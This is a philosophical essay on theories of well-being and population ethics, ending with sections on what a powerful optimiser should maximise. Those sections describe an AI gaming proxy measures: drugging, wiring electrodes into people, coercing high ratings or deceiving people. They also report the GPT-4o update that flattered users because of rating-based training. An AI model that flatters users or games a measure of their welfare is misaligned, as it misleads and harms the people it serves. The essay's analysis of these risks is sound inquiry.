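No number on the usual life satisfaction scale is marked as neutral, and a theorist could defend either of two zero points. One is the number people would choose for being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, which for many would presumably be 5. The other is the number they would choose for a life only just worth having, which might be lower, since a person can be dissatisfied with her life and still be glad she was born.

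On tranquilism, the neutral level is also the highest level, and every craving puts a life further below it.

### One day on several scales

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these choices. A woman spends six hours absorbed in her work, feeling no pleasure. She then has two pleasant hours with friends, at +2 an hour, and one hour of back pain, at −5, during which she badly wants the pain to stop. She spends the rest of the day asleep or feeling neither good nor bad. In a survey, she rates her satisfaction with her life 7 out of 10.

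| What counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pleasure and displeasure | 0 + 4 − 5 | −1 a day |
| The same, plus absorption at +1 an hour | 6 + 4 − 5 | +5 a day |
| Disturbance only | −5 | −5 a day |
| Life satisfaction, with zero at 2 | 7 − 2 | +5 |
| Life satisfaction, with zero at 5 | 7 − 5 | +2 |

Suppose she lives this same day 30,000 times, or for about 82 years. Her lifetime total is −30,000 if we count felt pleasure and displeasure, +150,000 if we also count absorption, and −150,000 if we count only disturbance.

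Suppose we could create a million people with lives like hers, without affecting anyone else. For a totalist who counts only feelings, this would make the world worse by 30 billion points. For one who also counts absorption, it would make the world better by 150 billion, and for one who counts only disturbance, worse by 150 billion. On the life satisfaction theory, it would be an improvement whether we put the zero at 2 or 5, because she answered 7. If she had answered 4, her life would be at +2 with the zero at 2, and at −1 with the zero at 5.

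Of the two +5 results in the table, one is a daily sum of hours and the other is a distance on a questionnaire. They therefore don't agree in any useful sense, and we can't average them.

If we count feelings and absorption together, the verdict changes when an absorbed hour is worth one sixth of a point, because six such hours would then exactly cancel the −1. A small disagreement about the value of absorption could therefore decide whether a million lives are worth creating. The same disagreement would often matter much less if we were comparing ways to improve her day, since some changes, such as treating her back, would help on almost any view.

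A strict hedonist must also say that it would have been better if these million people, who each rate their lives 7 out of 10, had never existed. He can reply that people rate their lives highly for many reasons, including pride in their work, and that a rating doesn't remove an hour of pain. But these people know how much that hour hurts and still think their lives are going well.

### Where people put the zero

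We could try to find the neutral level by asking people about it. Lucius Caviola and colleagues did something close to this in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). On average, participants thought a life needs considerably more happiness than suffering to be worthwhile, even if the two are equally intense. They also thought a population must contain at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population at all.

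The answers about single lives have two possible explanations. Participants may think that an hour of suffering counts for more than an equally intense hour of happiness. Or they may think that a life isn't worth having until it contains some surplus of happiness, which puts the zero point above an even balance of happiness and suffering. A life with no suffering and only a little pleasure is good on the first explanation but may not be worth having on the second. We can't tell which explanation is right from a ratio of happiness to suffering.

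Participants may also not have been adding up well-being. When the researchers varied how intense the feelings were, participants required at least 72 per cent of people to be in the greatest bliss imaginable to outweigh the worst suffering imaginable in the other 28 per cent. They required 82 per cent if the happy people were only very slightly happy. Suppose very slight happiness is +1 and the worst suffering is −100. A group of 82 very slightly happy people and 18 people in the worst suffering would have a total of −1,718, yet participants judged that the happiness outweighed the suffering. They seem to have mostly counted people, with little regard for how happy or unhappy those people were.

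Wording also matters a great deal. In a pilot study with 172 participants, researchers described a button that would create a world containing ten people who generally suffer, and asked how many generally happy people the world would also need before participants would push the button. The median answer was a hundred happy people for each unhappy one. In another pilot, 101 participants rated the creation of a new person from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). Creating a happy person scored 4.4 on average, barely above the midpoint, and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. But in the main study, people were about as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. These surveys are decent evidence that many people don't put the zero point at an even balance of happiness and suffering, but they don't give us a number to use in the sums above.

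### Lives barely worth living

Totalism implies that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion, so a little more than a trillion people at level 1 have a larger total. Parfit compared this to a heap of milk bottles that each contain a single drop, which could hold more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

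The definition of well-being determines what a life barely worth living is like. Discussions of the repugnant conclusion tend to describe such a life as drab, with bland food, piped music and no great pains. But on a felt-quality theory, the woman in the illustration would have such a life if her back pain were slightly milder, at −3.5 instead of −5, which would bring her day to +0.5. So the vast population in the repugnant conclusion could consist of people who are absorbed for six hours a day in work they love, have friends, and are satisfied with their lives. That makes the conclusion much less repugnant, but mainly because we suspect that the theory has undervalued these people's lives.

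On a desire theory, a life barely worth living might belong to someone with a few weak wishes, all fulfilled, or to someone with enormous ambitions who achieves slightly more than she fails to achieve. If absorption is all that counts, it might belong to someone who is absorbed in a phone game for ten minutes a day and indifferent the rest of the time. On a life satisfaction theory, it belongs to someone who finds her life very slightly better than middling if the zero is at 5, or to someone who is mostly dissatisfied if the zero is at 2.

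A totalist may therefore want to raise the zero so that lives just above it look attractive. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, explains why this doesn't help. Totalism also implies a negative version of the conclusion, on which a large enough population whose lives are very nearly worth living is worse than billions of people tortured all their lives. The higher we set the zero, the better the lives just below it are. If a comfortable life in a rich country is barely worth living, a large enough population with slightly less comfortable lives could be worse than the billions being tortured.

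Another option is to keep the neutral level but say that a new life improves the world only if it exceeds some higher "critical level". Suppose the neutral level is 2 on the life satisfaction scale and the critical level is 5. Someone who rates her life 4 has a life that is good for her but makes the world worse by one point. Someone who rates hers 1 has a life that is bad for her and makes the world worse by four. Adding five people at 4 is therefore worse than adding one person at 1, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. On this view, a vast population in which everyone is barely above 5 can also be better than any smaller, happier one, though this may be easier to accept.

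Rejecting totalism isn't enough to escape the repugnant conclusion either, because Parfit found an argument for that conclusion that doesn't rely on totals. The argument starts with a million people at level 100 and adds another million at level 50, without affecting anybody else. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have good lives and harm no one. If we then replace this population with two million people who are all at level 80, the average rises from 75 to 80 and everyone is equally well off, which seems better. It follows that two million people at level 80 are better than the original million at level 100. If we repeat the two steps often enough, we reach an enormous population at level 1.

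Many philosophers now accept the conclusion. They argue that we can't imagine a trillion of anything, so our sense that the larger population is worse may just come from failing to add up many small amounts. They may well be right about populations, but the same problem arises within a single life, where we don't have to imagine huge numbers of people.

### Haydn and the oyster

In his book on Mill's utilitarianism, Roger Crisp imagines a soul waiting in heaven for a life on earth. An angel offers it a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn's life includes success, friendship, travel and much enjoyment, and ends at seventy-seven. The oyster's life consists only of mild bodily pleasure, something like that of floating drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel, who has long been trying to get rid of the oyster's life,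 offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

Suppose Haydn's life is worth 10 points a year, or 770 altogether, and the oyster's is worth a thousandth of a point a year. The oyster's total passes Haydn's after 770,000 years. A hedonist who adds up intensity and duration should therefore advise the soul to take the oyster's life if it is long enough. In 1927, J. M. E. McTaggart accepted a similar conclusion, that a much longer "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness could be better than a million years of knowledge, love and pleasure. He predicted that many people would find this repugnant.

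Nebel points out that the second half of the oyster's life could be exactly like the first, in which case it is hard to see why the later pleasure should be worth less to the oyster. Unlike a person in a bath, the oyster can't get bored, and it doesn't remember the previous century.

Some satisfaction theorists can decline the angel's offer more easily. On a pure life satisfaction theory, an oyster, like a dog, has no well-being, however long it lives. An oyster may be unable to like or want anything, in which case an attitude theorist can also say that it has no well-being, though she would have to deny that its pleasure is really pleasure. But Crisp's example doesn't depend on oysters. The angel could instead offer the soul the life of a human being with no memory who is very slightly pleased at every moment to be lying in warm water. She is enjoying herself on Heathwood's definition, and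 her enjoyment adds up in the same way.

### Well-being that won't fit on one scale

The calculations about Haydn and the trillion people both assume that we can represent well-being by a single number. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any positive numbers *x* and *y*, however small *x* is, adding *x* to itself enough times gives more than *y*. Nebel proposes keeping totalism without representing well-being by a single number.

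He suggests that each life has two values, one for important goods and one for trivial goods, written (*i*, *t*). The important goods might be things like knowledge and friendship, and the trivial goods might be mild bodily pleasures. A neutral life is (0, 0). A life barely worth living has some trivial good and nothing important, such as (0, 1), and an excellent life has a positive *i*. To add up lives, we sum the important values and the trivial values separately.

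The simplest way to compare the totals is to count the outcome with the larger *i* as better and use *t* only to break ties. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, since a trillion lives at (0, 1) still have a total *i* of 0. But it implies that one excellent life is better than any number of mildly pleasant ones, and that a person should give up any amount of trivial pleasure for the tiniest gain in something important, which seems much too extreme.

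Nebel shows why totalists can't simply say that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mildly pleasant ones but that a single excellent life isn't, even if we might prefer that view. Suppose a million mild lives are at least as good as one excellent life. Totalists think we can assess a change without considering people it doesn't affect, so replacing one of the ten billion excellent lives with a million mild ones doesn't make the outcome worse. We can then replace each of the others in the same way. At the end there are ten thousand trillion mild lives and no excellent ones, and the outcome is at least as good as when we started.

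Nebel avoids this by denying that one of two outcomes must always be at least as good as the other. He compares such outcomes to the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good, because adding one great song to *Revolver* wouldn't necessarily make it the better album.

His final theory uses two thresholds, Δ for important goods and δ for trivial ones. One outcome is at least as good as another if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

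- It is ahead in important goods by more than Δ.
- It is at least level in both important and trivial goods.
- It is ahead in important goods and behind in trivial ones, and its lead divided by its shortfall is greater than Δ divided by δ.

Suppose that Δ is 10, δ is 1,000, an excellent life is (1, 0) and a mild one is (0, 1). Eleven excellent lives are then better than any number of mild lives, because their lead of 11 exceeds Δ. One excellent life is better than 50 mild ones, because 1/50 is greater than 10/1,000. But one excellent life is neither better nor worse than a million mild ones, nor equally good. The replacement argument can't begin, because a million mild lives are no longer at least as good as one excellent life.

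The theory still implies that no number of mild lives is better than one excellent life. This is hard to believe when we consider a series of lives that runs from excellent to barely worth living in very small steps. Somewhere in the series there must be a life that no number of lives like the next one would be better than, even though the two are almost identical. Nebel answers that it is vague where excellence ends, just as it is vague how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald. He adds that ordinary totalists have a similar problem at the neutral level, where one more nanosecond of mild pleasure can turn a life that isn't worth living into one that is.

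Risk creates another difficulty. Suppose we can either give millions of people a small treat or fund a school that has a tiny chance of producing several artistic geniuses. Nebel's theory implies that it is permissible to fund the school, however small the chance and however many people would miss their treat. He recognises that this may seem too permissive. He also says he has since developed serious doubts about whether two outcomes can fail to be comparable in the way his proposal requires.

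For satisfaction theorists, the main problem is what to count as important. Nebel's examples of important goods come mostly from objective lists, and he says that hedonists can't use his strategy unless they think some pleasures or pains take priority over others. John Stuart Mill is often thought to have given the pleasures of the intellect this kind of priority. A hedonist might similarly count Haydn's enjoyment of composing as important and the oyster's pleasure as trivial, but she has to explain why. If she says that composing is a worthwhile thing to enjoy, then something other than enjoyment is contributing to well-being. If she says that it feels different, she has to explain why a difference in feeling should matter so much. And if important pleasure can come in very small amounts, the repugnant conclusion returns, because we can imagine a trillion people who each enjoy one bar of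 a Haydn quartet.

### Whether new satisfactions add anything

Some philosophers avoid the repugnant conclusion by denying that satisfactions add up to anything above zero. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Knutsson ranks the chapter among the most important work in population ethics.

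Suppose the number of stars in the galaxy is odd, and a pill would make Ana want it to be odd. If every fulfilled desire is good for the desirer, we benefit Ana by giving her the pill, and benefit her more if the pill makes the desire stronger, which is hard to believe. Parfit's addict also seems to gain nothing from being given a desire and then having it fulfilled.

Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, quotes a similar thought from Peter Singer, who compared creating an unsatisfied preference to putting a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. This fits thirst rather well, since someone we made thirsty in order to give her a drink would have little reason to thank us. But it doesn't fit surprises. The passer-by who smells jasmine had no earlier desire for it, so the scent cancelled no debit, yet her walk seems better for it. Fehige could say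 that her desire began as the scent reached her, and so was never frustrated. That would explain why the scent wasn't bad for her, but not why it seems to have made her walk better.

Antifrustrationism and tranquilism both imply that an empty world can be better than one full of happy people. Suppose a billion people live long, joyful lives and get everything they want, except that one of them once misses a train and is annoyed for a minute. On Fehige's antifrustrationism, the joy and the satisfied preferences add nothing, and the missed train counts against this world, so a world that had always been empty would be slightly better. Tranquilism has the same implication, because the annoyance involves a craving and an empty world contains none. On both views, the two worlds would be equally good if nobody had missed the train.

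This doesn't mean that Fehige should want to kill everyone. People who already exist generally want to go on living, and many want humanity to continue after they die, so killing them would frustrate a great many preferences. A tranquilist who counts only experiences can't appeal to those preferences directly. She can appeal to the fear and grief that killing would cause, but she has little to say against a painless, unexpected and unmourned death unless she allows that things other than experience matter too.

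Ajantaival replies that the alternatives have implications that are at least as bad. If enough pleasure can always make up for suffering, a life with years of unbearable agony could be better than a completely untroubled one, as long as it had enough bliss at other times. Many people reject that, but they can do so without concluding that joy is worth nothing. Someone might hold that no amount of joy makes up for torture, but that the joy of a good marriage easily makes up for a minor trouble like missing a train.

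Defenders of the empty world also point out that no one exists there to be deprived of joy. But no one is there to be relieved at the absence of suffering either, and they still count that absence as an advantage. If the absence of suffering can make a world better without benefiting anyone, we need a further reason to think the absence of joy can't make it worse. One possible reason is that satisfying a preference can only bring a person back to zero, never above it, but this is the claim the two sides disagree about.

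## Choosing what a powerful optimiser should maximise

A tranquilist who thinks an empty world is at least as good as any other is unlikely to try to empty this one, because she has no means of doing so and presumably cares about her friends and the law. An optimiser is an agent that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure and brings it about. A powerful optimiser trying to minimise craving could get a perfect score by putting everyone permanently to sleep, and friends and the law would matter to it only if they affected the score.

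### The cheapest way to meet the wording

If a man asks a friend to make his sister happy on her birthday, he doesn't need to define "happy". Even a circular definition would do no harm, because the friend already knows roughly what he means, and it doesn't occur to her to drug his sister. An optimiser, by contrast, considers every option in its power and has no reason to prefer the normal ones. If a drug scores as well as a party and takes fewer resources, the optimiser uses the drug and puts the resources it saves into raising the score elsewhere.

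Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness from people's faces and voices, and rewarding them for producing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, replied in 2008 that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such results "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his examples, a machine given the goal of making us smile paralyses our facial muscles into a permanent grin, and one given the goal of making us happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

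Bostrom argues that such an intelligent machine may know what we meant, as people often reply it would, and still pursue the goal we gave it, which was not "do what we meant". Current language models interpret everyday requests sensibly, so a machine that mistakes a grin for happiness now seems an unlikely danger. The electrodes are a harder case because they needn't involve any misunderstanding. If they produce more pleasure than anything else could, a hedonist, who thinks well-being is felt pleasure, has to say that they give people exactly what is good for them.

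### What each definition would produce

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, 2012) tests several moral theories by imagining them as instructions to a hugely powerful genie that takes them literally. The same test is useful for definitions of enjoyment.

An optimiser that maximised felt pleasure would probably replace human beings before long. Suppose that a human life uses 1,000 units of energy and yields 100 units of pleasure, while a digital process that does nothing but enjoy itself uses one unit of energy and yields one of pleasure. The digital process produces ten times as much pleasure per unit of energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call such beings "happiness machines" and suggest that the most efficient arrangement might be a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The optimiser would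 also need a way to detect pleasure. If it did this by looking for a particular brain process, it might grow tissue that contained the process but felt nothing.

Reported satisfaction is the easiest measure to cheat. An optimiser could threaten people until they all rated their lives ten out of ten, or build machines that print "10".

An optimiser can fulfil desires by changing either the world or the desires. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that it could probably satisfy us more by rewiring our brains so that we wanted only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia that suited our present wishes. If we told it to count only the desires people already have, it would have to play rock and roll at a man's birthday party because he once wanted it, even if he had since come to prefer easy listening. On Heathwood's measure, people need only believe that they are getting what they want,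 so the optimiser could also deceive them.

Life satisfaction depends on the standards people use, and those are often easier to change than their lives. Raibley thought he would rate his circumstances higher after contemplating a war-torn country in detail, so an optimiser might raise satisfaction by showing everyone war documentaries. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous would rule out lies and indoctrination, but it's less clear that it would rule out documentaries, which could be entirely accurate.

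If absorption is the measure, the optimiser should give everyone a better version of the phone game that kept Ravi at the railway station for two hours. It would match the difficulty to each player's skill and keep the phone charged.

None of these outcomes refutes the definition that produces it. A hedonist can say that happiness machines put us off only because they are unfamiliar, and she may be right. But being unsure of a definition is a good enough reason not to give it to an optimiser, because the outcome could be irreversible and would leave little of what the other definitions count as good.

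### Ratings and feeds

Companies already train and select systems by how users respond to them, although these systems are much less powerful than Bostrom's machine. Marker, Lehman and Schwartz (2026) observe in *Beyond Satisfaction* that digital platforms commonly optimise for satisfaction, using signals such as ratings and likes, and so implicitly treat it as a stand-in for well-being.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores the model's responses using several reward signals, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of response that score well. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings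 in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

Ratings weren't the only cause of the chatbot's sycophancy. OpenAI's early view was that several changes, including ones to the chatbot's memory, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

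OpenAI made the more instructive mistake before the launch, when it relied on a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the update. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this, and the company launched. Such trials rely partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a training signal. If ratings reward flattery, the trial would reward it too, so it was a poor check on the training. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

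It doesn't follow that the update was bad for its users. A user whose chatbot called her business plan brilliant may have enjoyed the conversation, and on a strict hedonist view it was good for her while it lasted. The harm would come later, if she spent her savings on the plan. OpenAI's judgement that the ratings had misled it seems right, but the company didn't measure anyone's well-being.

Social media feeds allow a more direct comparison between measures. Platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared this with ranking by what users say they want. The researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) and collected the first ten posts the engagement ranking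 would have shown each of them, plus the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Participants wanted the engagement-ranked posts only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). They wanted the engagement-ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform.

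Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed from the ten posts that each participant most wanted to see. Its posts were less angry and made readers happier than those in the engagement-ranked feed. It was less hostile mainly because it left out posts from readers' political opponents and attacks on the readers' own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a real feed of this kind might look quite different.

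The readers' feelings show how hard it is to replace engagement with enjoyment. Compared with the newest posts, the engagement-ranked ones made people angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12, sadder by 0.09 and happier by 0.12. We can't subtract the bad feelings from the good ones, because a standard deviation of anger may not be as bad for someone as a standard deviation of happiness is good. Some people also enjoy being angry at their opponents.

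Two studies from 2026 support the finding that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they value. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X, who answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values. The platform's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports that 20 young adults put together an ideal news feed for an imaginary person and considered their feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. This is weaker evidence, because the participants were judging their own work and the researchers had excluded people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences.

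Meta has started using survey answers to rank videos on Facebook. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), it asks users to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches their interests, and claims significant improvements in matching and user retention. These ratings are probably a better measure than watch time. But people don't enjoy everything that interests them, so videos that score well could drift away from what they enjoy, as GPT-4o's answers seem to have done.

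This is good evidence that pushing hard on one measure can make another worse, or at least fail to improve it, but it isn't evidence about which measure is closest to well-being. The feed studies compare what people do with what they say they want or value, and a desire theorist, a hedonist and a life satisfaction theorist would interpret the gap differently. For example, the desire theorist might trust the stated preferences, while the hedonist would want to know how people felt over the whole evening.

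### Why copies of one life score highest

Suppose we solved these problems and knew exactly what well-being was. An optimiser could still produce a future that most people would find disappointing. William MacAskill derives this result in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay for a research organisation that studies the long-term future. He uses two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept:

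- **Pareto.** If two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second and someone is better off, the first is better.
- **Anonymity.** If two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

Suppose one world contains three very different people, a composer at well-being level 10, a farmer at 9 and a mathematician at 8. In a second world, the same people live equally different lives, but all three are at 10. By Pareto, the second world is better than the first. In a third world, three copies of the composer live exactly the same life at level 10. The second and third worlds both contain three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good. The three copies of the composer are therefore better than the original composer, farmer and mathematician.

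The argument works for any number of people and any theory of well-being, and it doesn't assume that we should add up well-being. The choice of theory determines only whose life gets copied. If digital minds are possible, a future civilisation could search for the life that yields the most well-being from a given amount of resources, then run it as many times as its resources allow. Yudkowsky had described something similar in 2009: a mind with nearly all human values except boredom that replays one excellent experience forever.

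Anyone who dislikes this result has to say what is wrong with the copies. None of them is bored, since none knows about the others, and each life is as good for the person living it as the composer's was for her. MacAskill thinks most of us would rather have many kinds of wonderful experience than relive a slightly better one endlessly, even if we could never get bored. He suggests that if variety matters within a life, it should matter across lives too. This step seems weak, because a single person can want variety for herself, while nobody in the world of copies misses anything. So if variety across lives is valuable, its value isn't part of anyone's well-being, and a satisfaction theorist could accept it only as an addition to her theory.

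### How alike are two enjoyments?

MacAskill developed his alternative, the Saturation View, with Christian Tarsney. Forethought compares it to lighting a colour wheel on which every possible kind of experience has a place, with similar kinds close together. A good experience lights its own place and a small area around it. The first few experiences of a kind make their area much brighter, but each further near-copy adds less, and no area can exceed a maximum brightness. Bad experiences light a second wheel in the same way, and the value of a world is the total light on the first wheel minus the total on the second.

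In MacAskill's simplified version, the wheel has nine cells in a square, and *x* units of well-being light a cell to a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). If we ignore light that spreads between cells, nine units in one cell give a total brightness of 0.9, while one unit in each cell gives 4.5 (9 × 0.5). When we include the spread, no number of copies of a single life can bring the total above 6, but a varied world can get as close to 9 as we like. The view also avoids the repugnant conclusion if barely good experiences can light only a small part of the wheel.

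The same ceiling causes a problem when it applies to suffering. If a great deal of one kind of suffering already exists, adding more of it makes the world only very slightly worse, so it could be right to add an enormous amount to create one barely good experience. MacAskill considers such cases the strongest objection to his view. He could remove the ceiling for suffering, but then a tiny chance of a vast amount of suffering might outweigh everything else. He prefers to set the ceiling so high that it would matter only if there were astronomical numbers of near-copies.

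An optimiser would also need to know how far apart any two experiences are on the wheel. MacAskill suggests that an experience's place could depend on qualities such as joy, contentment or awe, on its complexity, on which sense it involves, and on what it is about. Its overall pleasantness or unpleasantness determines how much light it gives, so it does not affect its place. Whether this produces any variety worth having depends on what enjoyment is.

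If Bramble is right that all pleasures contain the same pleasant feeling, and we compare experiences only by what makes them good, then all pleasures count as the same and a world full of copies of one experience comes out best after all. We could distinguish pleasures by also comparing sights, sounds and thoughts, but on Bramble's theory those features don't make an experience good, so it is unclear why varying them should make a world better. If Labukt is right that there are several pleasant tones, good experiences form a separate region for each tone, and nobody knows how many tones there are.

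On an attitude theory, the natural way to distinguish enjoyments is by what people enjoy. But then an optimiser could produce variety very easily, by creating one mind that is delighted by the number 7, another by the number 8, and so on. A felt-quality theory has a similar problem if we distinguish experiences too finely, since a trillion warm baths at slightly different temperatures would count as a trillion kinds of pleasure. If we distinguish them too coarsely, hearing Bach might count as a near-copy of hearing Rachmaninoff.

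MacAskill could answer that the wheel should reflect only variety worth having, as determined by our considered moral judgements. He leaves open whether distances on the wheel match any independent notion of similarity. Relying on moral judgements is a reasonable way to develop a theory among people who roughly agree about examples such as Bach and baths. But it gives the optimiser a circular definition, because we must already know which differences between enjoyments matter before we can draw the wheel.

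### Which digital minds would count

The optimiser must also decide which beings can enjoy anything. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss this question in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with written records of its observations, goals and plans, which it consults before acting. They argue that some language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories of well-being such agents would have well-being even if they weren't conscious.

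On Heathwood's original definition, being pleased is wanting something for its own sake and believing that one has it. Suppose an agent's records contain the goal that a certain file exist and the information that it does. If those entries amount to a desire and a belief, the agent is pleased, and an optimiser maximising pleasure could fill every data centre with such agents and files. Heathwood could reply that the agent isn't genuinely attracted to the file, but the optimiser would then need a way to recognise genuine attraction, which is already hard to do in human cases such as smokers.

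A felt-quality theorist would count an agent only if it felt something. Someone who defined well-being by life satisfaction might count any agent that could sincerely judge its life, but would then have to explain what sincerity is for a program. So an optimiser could mistakenly put all our resources into minds that feel nothing, or ignore minds that feel a great deal because they lack the brain process it looks for.

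Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if there are many digital minds, they will greatly outnumber biological ones. Treating them as ordinary software might leave them far worse off than they could have been. But if people gave them full voting rights, digital minds could soon control most of society, which would be a disaster on views that attach special importance to human values.

### The cost of a slightly wrong theory

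For now, we can often get by without settling what well-being is, because money, education and health care tend to help people on any of the main theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is an accident of our circumstances. A civilisation that could design new kinds of being could produce bliss without friendship or knowledge, or fulfilled desires with hardly any good feeling. It would lose almost everything of value if it filled the universe with happiness machines and an objective-list theory was true, and it would waste most of its resources on people with rich and demanding lives if felt pleasure was all that mattered.

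They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best we could realistically hope for. To illustrate why such futures may be rare, they treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value in that range, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only about 0.07.

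These numbers assume that the factors are multiplied. If they were added instead, one bad score would matter much less, and a strict hedonist wouldn't accept things like autonomy as separate factors. But the hedonist still needs the right definition of pleasure, and on her view a future with the wrong one could be worth close to nothing, or could even have negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which would be easy to produce. If absorption can hide strain as well as pleasure, a universe of perfectly absorbed minds might be such a future.

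Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the best experiences may be far better than merely good ones, so an optimiser with a slightly wrong target would miss most of the available value. They mention a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is rather weak support, since respondents were comparing memories, and an intense experience needn't be enjoyable. The argument matters most if value keeps growing in proportion to the resources we use well. If the value we can add is limited, we may be able to make up for inefficient enjoyment by producing more of it, although Moorhouse and MacAskill think most theories with such a limit are demanding in other ways.

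### Using several definitions

We could give the optimiser several definitions instead of one, but adding up the scores wouldn't help much. Suppose a happiness machine scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for life satisfaction, while a person who uses the same resources scores 10 and 8. The optimiser would choose the machine, because its total is 100 and the person's is 18. If we count only the lower of the two scores, the person gets 8 and the machine gets 0, which is more sensible. But this rule requires a common scale for pleasure and life satisfaction, and the optimiser could still look for the being that does well on both with the fewest resources, perhaps someone with electrodes in her brain and very low standards. Each further condition probably increases the resources needed to cheat, but it isn't obvious when we should stop adding conditions.

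We could instead divide the resources among several definitions. If we gave a fifth of the universe to each of five, we would be sure of getting a fifth of the possible value, as long as one of the five was right. That falls well short of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a mostly great future. If value grows in proportion to resources and we think the five are equally likely to be right, the expected value is also no higher than if we gave everything to one of them. Dividing is still attractive to anyone who would rather have a fifth for certain than a one-in-five chance of everything.

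### Learning from people's judgements

Another response is to let the optimiser learn what people value from their judgements, so that nobody has to write a definition. It could learn from many more examples than a philosopher could collect, and it might notice distinctions that nobody has put into words. But OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was also a record of people's judgements, and the model seems to have learned from it partly to please the judges. A more powerful optimiser would be better at pleasing them and could change what they wanted. Asking people to reflect first would presumably help, but the simulated feed based on what users said they wanted still kept the attacks on their opponents. People also disagree about cases such as the surgeon's, and the optimiser would need some way to choose between their judgements.

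The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists with an interest in philosophy, thinks the whole project is a mistake. Its *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that MacAskill is wrong to treat variety as one more ingredient of a good future, because variety is how people find out what is good. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living" because nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit a person. Karl Popper argued that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. A fixed map of possible experiences leaves out whatever people have yet to discover, and a theorist who draws the map to fit his own intuitions will get the results he wants.

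This is a strong objection to giving an optimiser a finished map. If we had drawn one before anyone had heard an orchestra, we would probably have left out a good deal. It is less convincing as an objection to comparing futures at all, and the Cosmos Institute itself accepts that some futures are much better than others. Experiments in living also have to be evaluated. Someone who tries life as a fisherman has to judge whether it suits him, and if he judges by whether he enjoys it, we still have to say what enjoyment is. But the experiments do allow mistakes to be corrected, because he can go home and his neighbours can learn from him.

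### Declining to maximise

We could also ask the optimiser for less by setting a target, such as a world in which everyone rates her life at least seven out of ten, and having it stop there. But threatening people may be the easiest way to get these ratings, whether the target is seven or ten. A target doesn't limit the means the optimiser uses, so we would also have to restrict it to familiar ones, such as medicine, schools and shorter commutes, whose effects on people we already understand fairly well.

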